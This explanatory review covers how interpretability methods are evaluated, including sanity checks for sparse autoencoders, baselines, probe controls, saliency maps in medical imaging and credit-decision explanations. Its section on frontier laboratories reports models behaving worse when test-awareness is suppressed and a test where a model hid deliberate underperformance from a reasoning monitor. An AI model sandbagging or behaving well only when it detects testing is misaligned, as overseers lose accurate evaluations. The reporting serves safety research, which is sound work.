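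Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. Their title echoes that of the 2018 saliency paper, though their reference list doesn't include it. The SAEs they studied have separate weights for detecting directions and for rebuilding the activations:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

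The columns of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, and the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when each one is active. Korznikov and colleagues trained three constrained versions. One froze the decoder at its random starting values, and another froze the encoder in the same way. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only if its cosine with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

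They compared these with a fully trained SAE on several standard measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing measures how well one direction, or a handful, can detect a concept such as a positive review. Causal editing swaps SAE values between prompts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The table gives results for one type of SAE in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

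| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one direction | Probing, five directions | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that handicapped versions of SAEs "match" trained ones is too strong. In their summary, the handicapped versions score 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, measured by description scores, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different handicapped versions, and no single version matches the trained SAE throughout. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

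The editing result is also weaker evidence about random directions than it seems. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would fail the first part, pass the second and score about 0.5. The SAE with fully random directions scored 0.55, barely higher. The soft-frozen version did well, but a cosine of 0.8 leaves each direction a learned component of length 0.6, enough to point partly towards a real feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68.

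Their main conclusion still holds despite these objections. A researcher who cites a description score of 0.90 as proof that an SAE found the model's own features has to explain why a heavily restricted SAE scores almost as high. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

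Both groups say they are criticising the evaluation rather than SAEs in general. Both also recommend random comparisons for future work, which suggests that SAE researchers had not been making them routinely.

### Compare with something simpler

In the 2018 test by Hooker and colleagues, several well-known saliency methods did no better than random rankings of pixels. The equivalent test for SAEs is whether they outperform a method that takes much less work on the same task.

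Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with several such methods at detecting concepts and at steering. They took 500 concepts for each test from the published labels of SAE directions for two Gemma models. A language model wrote 144 short training examples for each concept, half of them with the concept and half without. For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

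$$s = \frac{3}{1/r_{\text{concept}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. Steering that forces the Golden Gate Bridge into every sentence and ruins the answer therefore scores 0.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the difference of means was among the best methods. SAEs did worse than the difference of means on both tests, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels. But the other methods had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of each concept. Researchers train SAEs without labels and have to rely on descriptions that may be wrong.

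In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would improve steering with SAEs. They matched SAE directions with the tags users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A direction got the tag "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. With these labels, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting.

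This is a partial rebuttal, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. They kept only the 50 best matches after removing directions that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and they chose a separate steering strength for each. Their result shows that an SAE contains some directions that steer well, but not that a user who needs a particular concept will find one for it. They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters when judging how well an SAE describes the model, but someone who only wants to control the output can always write a prompt.

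Results on other tasks were similar. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training examples, and needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for uses such as spotting spurious cues and poor-quality data, but that simple methods achieved similar results. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted some months earlier.

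Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects. They had also helped to build Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that AxBench tested, so they had reason to hope for a better result, which makes their negative findings more credible. These findings also show that SAE researchers did apply this lesson, though only after they had put a lot of work into the method.

### Control for what the probe itself can learn

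A probe can classify activations correctly because the model has worked out the answer, or because the probe has memorised which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to tell these apart in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech. In the control task, each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it everywhere, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define

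$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For parts of speech, they found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. Kim and colleagues had used the scores of random concept vectors for a similar purpose in TCAV.

Other researchers soon questioned the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it imitates the real task poorly, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but gets only one label in the control, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov instead measured how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which takes into account the effort needed to predict them.

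Selectivity can also rank probes wrongly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts reached about 94.3% accuracy on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control, a selectivity of 19.8 points. By this measure, it was the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Activations can help with the control task even though its labels are random, because they identify the word and each word always has the same label.

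Researchers still use control tasks despite these problems. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original design for parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activation patching. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when a researcher patches it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263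 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This control is better than a copy of the 2019 design because it tests for the shortcut most likely to mislead in this experiment.

### Intervene instead of relying on correlation

A selective probe can still find information that the model never uses. By 2018, Bau and colleagues were switching off units in image generators to see whether the objects those units were labelled with disappeared, and Giulianelli and others were using probes to change a language model's activations. Huang and colleagues later showed that neuron explanations have a similar problem, since choosing neurons by their descriptions was little help in finding the ones that changed the model's answers.

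Researchers have largely kept the lesson about intervention. Wu and colleagues describe intervention as the dominant approach to understanding language models, and activation patching, steering and circuit research all depend on it. But a single intervention can support several explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper arguing for stricter statistics in the field, gives a minimal example in which several circuits account for the same output. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher looking for the circuit switches off everything outside a candidate set of nodes and checks whether the output stays the same. It does with A alone, with B alone and with both. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone.

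If the researcher instead sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes passes both tests. The right interventions are obvious in this network, but in a language model nobody knows in advance where the duplicate pathways are. The paper cites work by Méloux and others and by Sutter and others in which causal methods produced explanations even for random networks, so a researcher who intervenes still needs a randomised comparison.

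### Test whether the explanation helps with a task

Early tests with people were often discouraging. In a 2020 study, for example, Adebayo and colleagues found that participants could not identify defective networks from saliency maps.

Evaluations of SAEs often use a language model where earlier tests used people. Heap, Korznikov, Wu and their colleagues all had language models write or judge the material they scored. This lets researchers check thousands of directions, but it doesn't show whether a person given a direction's description would find a fault sooner or predict the model's behavior better.

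Research on SAEs has come closer to testing whether explanations improve a tool. Detecting harmful prompts is a real task with a measurable result, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test interpretability methods on such tasks against strong baselines. Without a strong baseline, an SAE classifier that caught 90% of harmful prompts would look useful even if a linear probe could catch 95%.

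### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

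*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, as a statistician would treat an average from a survey. They would state which questions $q$ about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors $D$. An explanation $e$ then has an expected error of

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

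For a circuit, a question might be what the model outputs when a certain attention head is off. If several explanations have the same low error, the researcher should report all of them. The result should also come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with alternatives, such as a random network. If the researcher repeats the analysis on $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random networks that score at least as well})}{B + 1}$$

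With 20 random networks, a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network does equally well, the p-value rises to 0.095.

The test changes some familiar findings. Linear probes detected sentiment far better than chance in every layer of BERT, but in no layer significantly better than in 100 random copies of BERT. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because even a random network passes on which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are often enough to detect it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. When probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M, the last layers clearly beat random ones, but much of the information was already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

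The compute needed depends on the method. The paper points out that researchers can often test probes without retraining the model, and that some comparisons take only one run of it. SAEs need more compute because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU for each SAE, so 20 random networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer and setting. Their three handicapped SAEs would take about 36 hours. A few random comparisons that show the size of the gap may be a better use of that time than a p-value, especially since the paper concedes that beating a random network is a low bar.

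Stating the question and the alternatives takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed several of the problems above. The proposal sensibly exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with ideas rather than test them, but a researcher who later presents such an idea as a finding would still have to test it.

| Lesson | Early demonstration | Later repetition | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
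| Compare with a randomised model | Adebayo and colleagues, saliency maps, 2018 | Heap and colleagues, 2025; Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | Learned again for SAEs, and not yet routine |
| Compare with something simpler | Hooker and colleagues, random pixel rankings, 2018 | Wu and colleagues, Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Learned again; AxBench now offers a shared comparison |
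| Control for what the probe can learn | Hewitt and Liang, parts of speech, 2019 | *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 2026 | Kept in research on probes, with disputes about the best control |
| Intervene | Bau and colleagues, image generators, 2018 | Huang and colleagues, neuron explanations, 2023 | Widely followed, but duplicate pathways can leave several explanations |
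| Test whether it helps with a task | Adebayo and colleagues, defective networks, 2020 | Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Partly followed: automated tasks are common, but language models often replace human participants |

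## Who still uses the older methods, and do they help?

Saliency maps are still the usual way to explain a neural network that reads medical images. The most common kind is Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap computed from the network's last convolutional layer. The table shows counts from four reviews, in this order: *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*.

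| Images | Basis of the count | Grad-CAM | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, in studies where clinicians judged the explanations | 51 studies | 20 | SHAP, 9 |
| Dental | 76 uses of a method in 61 studies | 36 | Attention maps, 9 |
| Three-dimensional scans | 32 studies | 21, including variants | LRP, 5 |
| Photographs of the mouth | 127 studies | 31 | Attention maps, 5 |

The first three reviews are about explanation methods, so they show which method researchers choose but not how often researchers use one. The oral cancer review covers AI studies in general, and only 47 of its 127 studies used any explanation method. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 40 of 213 did.

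The other older methods are much rarer. TCAV appears in three of the 51 studies with clinicians, and network dissection in none. Two still used guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test on ordinary photographs. These figures count research papers, not hospitals, and only four of the 51 studies tested explanations during real or nearly real patient care.

### Do the maps improve diagnosis?

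Of the 34 studies that directly measured clinicians' decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Ud Din and colleagues count among the 23 a study in which most of the gain came from the AI's prediction, not the map. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The map added 0.8 points, or about seven correct readings out of 875, which wasn't statistically significant. When the map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

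A study that compares "no AI" with "AI plus map" can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the map. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* has a different problem. Three radiologists read the same 912 images twice, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, so practice or memory could explain part of both gains.

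Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians. The better studies give little support for heatmaps. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location, and the added detail made them less accurate. In another, 45 emergency doctors saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 in their normal work, and didn't change their diagnoses. That result doesn't count against Grad-CAM in particular, since the predictions had no effect either.

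There is at least one sizeable positive result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations added. This is the right comparison, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). But only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

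Even a real gain in average accuracy doesn't show that an explanation helps clinicians notice the AI's mistakes. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor follows it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. She gets 72 cases right by following it and 2 by rejecting it, for a total of 74. If she follows the AI 90% of the time after seeing an attractive saliency map, she gets 81 + 1 = 82 right. Her accuracy rises by eight percentage points even though the map doesn't help her judge which predictions to trust, and she now catches only one of the AI's ten mistakes instead of two.

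Few studies have examined this problem, and their results are worrying. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time whatever form the explanation took, including SHAP, even though the AI had misclassified some of the cases. In a larger experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those heatmaps by hand rather than computing them from a network, so a more faithful saliency formula would not necessarily solve the problem.

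Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety in this sense, and two of them found a benefit. One of those two showed clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. Both kinds of explanation make clinicians compare alternatives, which a heatmap doesn't require.

Explanations based on concepts also look promising, but the evidence is thin. Ten radiologists looking for prostate lesions on MRI scans rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In a separate study of the same task, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on concepts, including TCAV. They reported better understanding and more trust, and scored the lesions more accurately. Both studies were small and their designs differed, so they don't show that TCAV helps more than attribution maps, but they are a reason to compare the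 two directly.

Clinicians' own opinions are not a good substitute for such tests. Of 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it, but higher trust is harmful when the AI is wrong. A study of 27 ophthalmologists found that they often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

A model that decides on loans may take ten or twenty entries from a table, such as income and existing debt, rather than thousands of pixels, and each entry already has a name.

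In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a passing score isn't enough. The official commentary doesn't require any one method of choosing the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones for a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who just passed. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

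For a scorecard that simply adds up points, the first of these gives the same numbers as SHAP. If $s_i$ is the number of points for factor $i$, and SHAP uses all applicants as its baseline, then

$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[s_i(X_i)]$$

where $x_i$ is this applicant's value and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all applicants. The second way amounts to changing the baseline. In this invented example, the passing score is 110 and the applicant has 95:

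| Factor | Applicant's points | Difference from all applicants | Difference from those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | −10 | −15 |
| Income | 25 | −20 | −3 |
| Existing debt | 20 | −5 | +3 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | −5 | −2 |

Income is the main reason for refusal under the first comparison and payment history is the main reason under the second, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Each answer is correct for its baseline. The second is probably more useful to someone who wants to know why they narrowly failed.

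A neural network or a large collection of decision trees doesn't assign separate points to each factor, but SHAP can divide up its score as if it did. Lenders still have to make sure that the reasons they state describe the factors the model actually used. This is harder when inputs are correlated, because the order of the reasons can be unstable.

European law emphasizes ranking factors less. Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most medical imaging software falls under a different part of the Act, so this right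 generally doesn't cover it.

EU data protection law gives people a related right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that giving someone a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result.

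The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues makes SHAP a poor basis for that kind of answer. A lender would do better to change the income in the application and run the model again. None of these rules requires SHAP, LIME or any other attribution method, and they aren't evidence of how many lenders use one.

### From ten inputs to a long text

Shapley values can be defensible for a loan model but weak for a chatbot, partly because a chatbot has far more inputs. With ten inputs, a computer can calculate the values exactly by trying all 1,024 combinations of present and absent inputs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about $10^{301}$ combinations, so any practical method has to sample a tiny fraction of them or treat whole sentences as single inputs. In the second case, the way the user groups the words affects the scores.

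Removing an input is also harder to define. Replacing one applicant's income with another's usually describes a plausible person, although correlated inputs can produce odd cases, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. But deleting "not" from the prompt "Do not delete the files" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in the model's reply shows that the word mattered, but the model is now carrying out a different request, so assigning "not" a share of the original reply makes little sense.

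The biggest difference is that a refused applicant wants to know which of a few factors lowered one number, while someone investigating a chatbot may want to know whether it internally represented its answer as false, or whether it behaved well only because it detected signs of a test. Even correct scores for every word of the prompt can't answer either of the chatbot questions. Word scores are more useful for narrower questions, such as which document in the prompt a model took a date from.

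### What frontier laboratories report

Developers of the largest language models do investigate such questions, and they describe some of their methods in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic names three interpretability methods it tried as practical tools: sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, attribution graphs and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

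Anthropic also steered Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal representations of being tested. According to passages thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, or, as Anthropic points out, thinking about whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. The steering experiment alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

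OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more routine use of activations. While the model writes, classifiers detect patterns in its activations that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. If they find one, the system pauses the reply and a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. They do the same job as a reading direction, though the card doesn't state whether they are linear. It also gives results only for the monitoring system as a whole, so we can't tell how much the classifiers contribute.

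The table adds Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 and *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Technique | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Probes or activation classifiers | Opus 4.7: monitoring for signs of concerning behaviour | Blocking harmful replies; unspecified "probes" also identify refusals in biology tests |
| Steering | Opus 4.6: suppressing awareness of being tested | Not described |
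| SAE features | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Not described |
| Attribution to internal parts | Opus 4.6: attribution graphs; Mythos Preview: gradient scores for SAE features | Not described |
| Explanations of single neurons | None named in these accounts | Not described |
| Saliency over inputs | None named in these accounts | Not described |

A laboratory may still use a method that has no entry, because system cards omit a lot of internal research and short accounts of them name only the main techniques. The entries do fit published research, where gradient attribution has moved from a model's inputs to its internal parts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used gradients to find which SAE features mattered causally, including features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass".

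OpenAI may come to rely more on activations because Astra's written reasoning is becoming less informative. In one test, OpenAI told models to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes on questions about dangerous knowledge, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative, but the card doesn't report whether it would have caught the mistakes this monitor missed.

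## Were the methods refuted, or did researchers move elsewhere?

Tests may have discredited the older methods, or researchers may have left them behind when they moved from image classifiers to text generators. If tests drove the change, methods that passed should have stayed in use and those that failed should have disappeared, even among people who still study images. If the move to text drove it, methods should have faded in language research and survived in image research, whether or not they passed. Tests also can't explain any decline that happened before they were published.

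### Where the name came from

Chris Olah, who started OpenAI's interpretability team and later moved to Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in public in his group's articles on circuits in image models, published from March 2020 to April 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote two posts from 2024 in which Olah explains that he wanted to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, which many of his colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted around 2018. One senior colleague, put off by them, told him all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah hoped a new name would persuade people like this colleague to reconsider the field.

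This is evidence that the methods were refuted, because the distrust came before the circuits group turned to language in 2021. But the colleague's verdict was much broader than the test results justified. The plain gradient had passed the randomisation test of 2018, and that test had nothing to do with circuits. A few failures seem to have damaged the reputation of a whole family of methods, which neither explanation predicts. The story is also one person's recollection, several years later, of what his colleagues thought.

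The term has since become much vaguer. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use, from the study of causal mechanisms inside a network to any interpretability research. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still excludes attribution to inputs from the term, as Olah intended. Yet researchers now apply the same gradient formulas to a model's internal parts and call that mechanistic.

### The move from images to text

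In 2020, machine learning research was largely about images. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count of that year's papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. More than three times as many referred to CVPR, a computer vision conference, as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The count covers all of machine learning, so it doesn't show how interpretability researchers divided their time.

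Researchers who studied the inside of language models had held their own workshop since 2018, and ACL's main conference had added a track for them in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the circuits researchers and their followers entered this field without engaging the people already there. Many newcomers came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, and joined because they feared language models could threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, so many established researchers didn't know about this work.

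This history supports the explanation that researchers moved elsewhere. Saliency maps had never been the main tool in language research, so anyone who moved there from computer vision would have seen fewer of them even if the maps had passed every test.

But the border between the two groups was never clear. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the editing method ROME, even though he credited patching to the paper that introduced ROME. Yonatan Belinkov, who complained in 2023 that newcomers ignored earlier work, co-wrote that paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers by professional network and background. Whether "the mechanistic community" reinvented something therefore depends partly on who counts as a member.

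### Sharkey's waves

Lee Sharkey's June 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, attributes each change in the field to problems within the research. It uses the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea that a science works within shared assumptions until unsolved problems pile up. In the first wave, simply showing that a network contained interpretable structure was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons ended this wave. The second, built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), still has no satisfactory definition of a feature, and larger SAEs tend to split the features found by smaller ones. Sharkey thinks a third wave might decompose a model's weights instead of its activations, though he says current methods for this aren't robust or scalable enough.

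Methods that interpret single neurons were refuted, but the move to language also made their problem worse. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, said that transformers show much more superposition than vision models. He suggested that this is because language models need to represent far more concepts, and because most of those concepts are rare, which favours superposition. A single photograph can contain many vertical edges, while Olah guessed that his own name might appear once in a hundred million tokens or less. A method that labels single neurons could therefore work tolerably in an image network and badly in a language model, even if nobody had shown that it was wrong about images.

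*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* credits several early papers from mainstream machine learning, including the one that introduced gradient saliency maps. A commenter's complaint that its history leaves out explainable AI, apart from researchers linked to the rationalist community, is therefore overstated. But the post's account of the first wave doesn't mention TCAV, network dissection or the tests of saliency maps, so it doesn't show whether those tests changed anyone's mind.

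The commenter also objected that mechanistic methods keep failing in the same ways as the methods Olah wanted to distance himself from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this objection by listing failures of newer causal methods alongside those of saliency maps, concept vectors and neuron labels. If failed tests were enough to end a method, some of the newer ones should be disappearing too. This has partly happened with SAEs, which Google DeepMind's team gave a lower priority after disappointing results, while other groups kept working on them.

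### What reinvention cost

In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly that interpretability researchers in the safety community were repeating and renaming work others had already done, partly because some of them advised newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature. He had co-written a survey with 21 sections on interpretability methods, of which only one was about circuits and only four drew substantially on work from the safety community. These counts are only a rough indication of how much research lay outside that community, because they depend on how the survey divided up the subject.

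In one of his looser comparisons, Casper likened the search for circuits to program synthesis, in which software writes a program that fits given examples or requirements. One reader replied that the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Another said that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself. Casper asked for the best case for that view. Superposition may provide one, though it was also his longest example of researchers renaming an old idea.

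Researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper on word vectors had already used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition". Neuroscientists had published the kind of sparse coding behind SAEs in 1996 and had known about neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998. Olah drew attention to the problem of polysemantic neurons in 2018, but SAEs for language models arrived only in 2022 and 2023, so not knowing the older work delayed them by at most four or five years. Sharkey guesses that knowing the neuroscience would have saved some time but not a huge amount. The new framing also helped, because the toy models of 2022 set off the search for a practical solution. But someone who searches for "superposition" may still never find the papers on entanglement.

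The main problem for activation patching was misplaced credit, which doesn't affect how the experiment works. Two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020, but Nanda's guide attributed it to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper.

The neglect of random baselines probably did more harm. By 2019, language researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. SAEs became popular in 2023, but it was not until 2025 that a published test showed that description scores barely distinguished a large trained model from a random one. Until then, researchers used those scores to judge whether SAEs worked. Knowing the older literature might have prompted an earlier test, but it wouldn't have guaranteed one, since researchers already knew about random baselines from saliency maps.

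The newcomers repeated some old work, but they also found new things. Language researchers had already described what individual attention heads do, but the discovery of induction heads showed how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticize the newcomers' habits, say this discovery excited established researchers too.

### What the counts show

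Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 papers on interpretability from three machine learning conferences. The table shows the share mainly about each topic:

| Conference | Saliency and other feature attribution | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 18.4% to 11.1% | 17.7% to 23.4% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 23.7% to 24.7% | 7.9% to 17.3% |
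| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 15.2% to 15.3% | 19.6% to 30.1% |

Mechanistic work grew at all three conferences, while saliency work declined only at NeurIPS. This doesn't look like a general move away from saliency, but the figures start well after the main tests and the move to language, so they can't show an earlier decline. They also count whole families of methods, so a switch from guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM wouldn't change the saliency figures. The language model's classifications also contain errors. They matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers.

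In 2025, saliency was more common at the vision conference CVPR (23.1%) than at ACL (8.9%), and mechanistic work was less common (7.7% against 26.8%), as we would expect if researchers had moved elsewhere. But the percentages fit totals of 26 papers at CVPR and 56 at ACL, which would mean only six and five saliency papers. With so few papers, the differences could be due to chance.

The research literature as a whole tells a different story from the one about language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the number of publications found in Web of Science, a database of academic publications:

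| Search term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The figure in the second row is far too low. About 19% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, or roughly 120 from six conference meetings, were mechanistic, and forum posts would add many more. Even so, research on explainable AI more than doubled in two years. Some researchers moved to language models, while a larger group working elsewhere kept growing.

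Grad-CAM remains important to that larger group. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) maps the works cited by articles on explainable AI from 2015 to 2025 and finds that the papers introducing Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, are among the strongest references in one of the field's main clusters. But the study selected articles with "explainable AI" or a similar phrase in the title, so it would miss most research on circuits.

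Test results may matter less to users than either explanation implies. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used or studied explanation methods, most of them academics. When asked why they chose a method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and only 29% said rigorous research supported it. Feature attribution was the most common choice, at 71%, compared with 12% for mechanistic interpretability.

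### Which explanation fits each method

| Method | What refutation predicts | What happened | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Survival, since it passed the randomisation test | Not among the leading methods for medical images, but common for scoring the internal parts of language models | Migration, for language models only |
| Grad-CAM | Unclear, since its result depended on the measure | Still the leading method for medical images | Migration |
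| Guided backpropagation | Disappearance | Rare even for medical images | Refutation, weakly |
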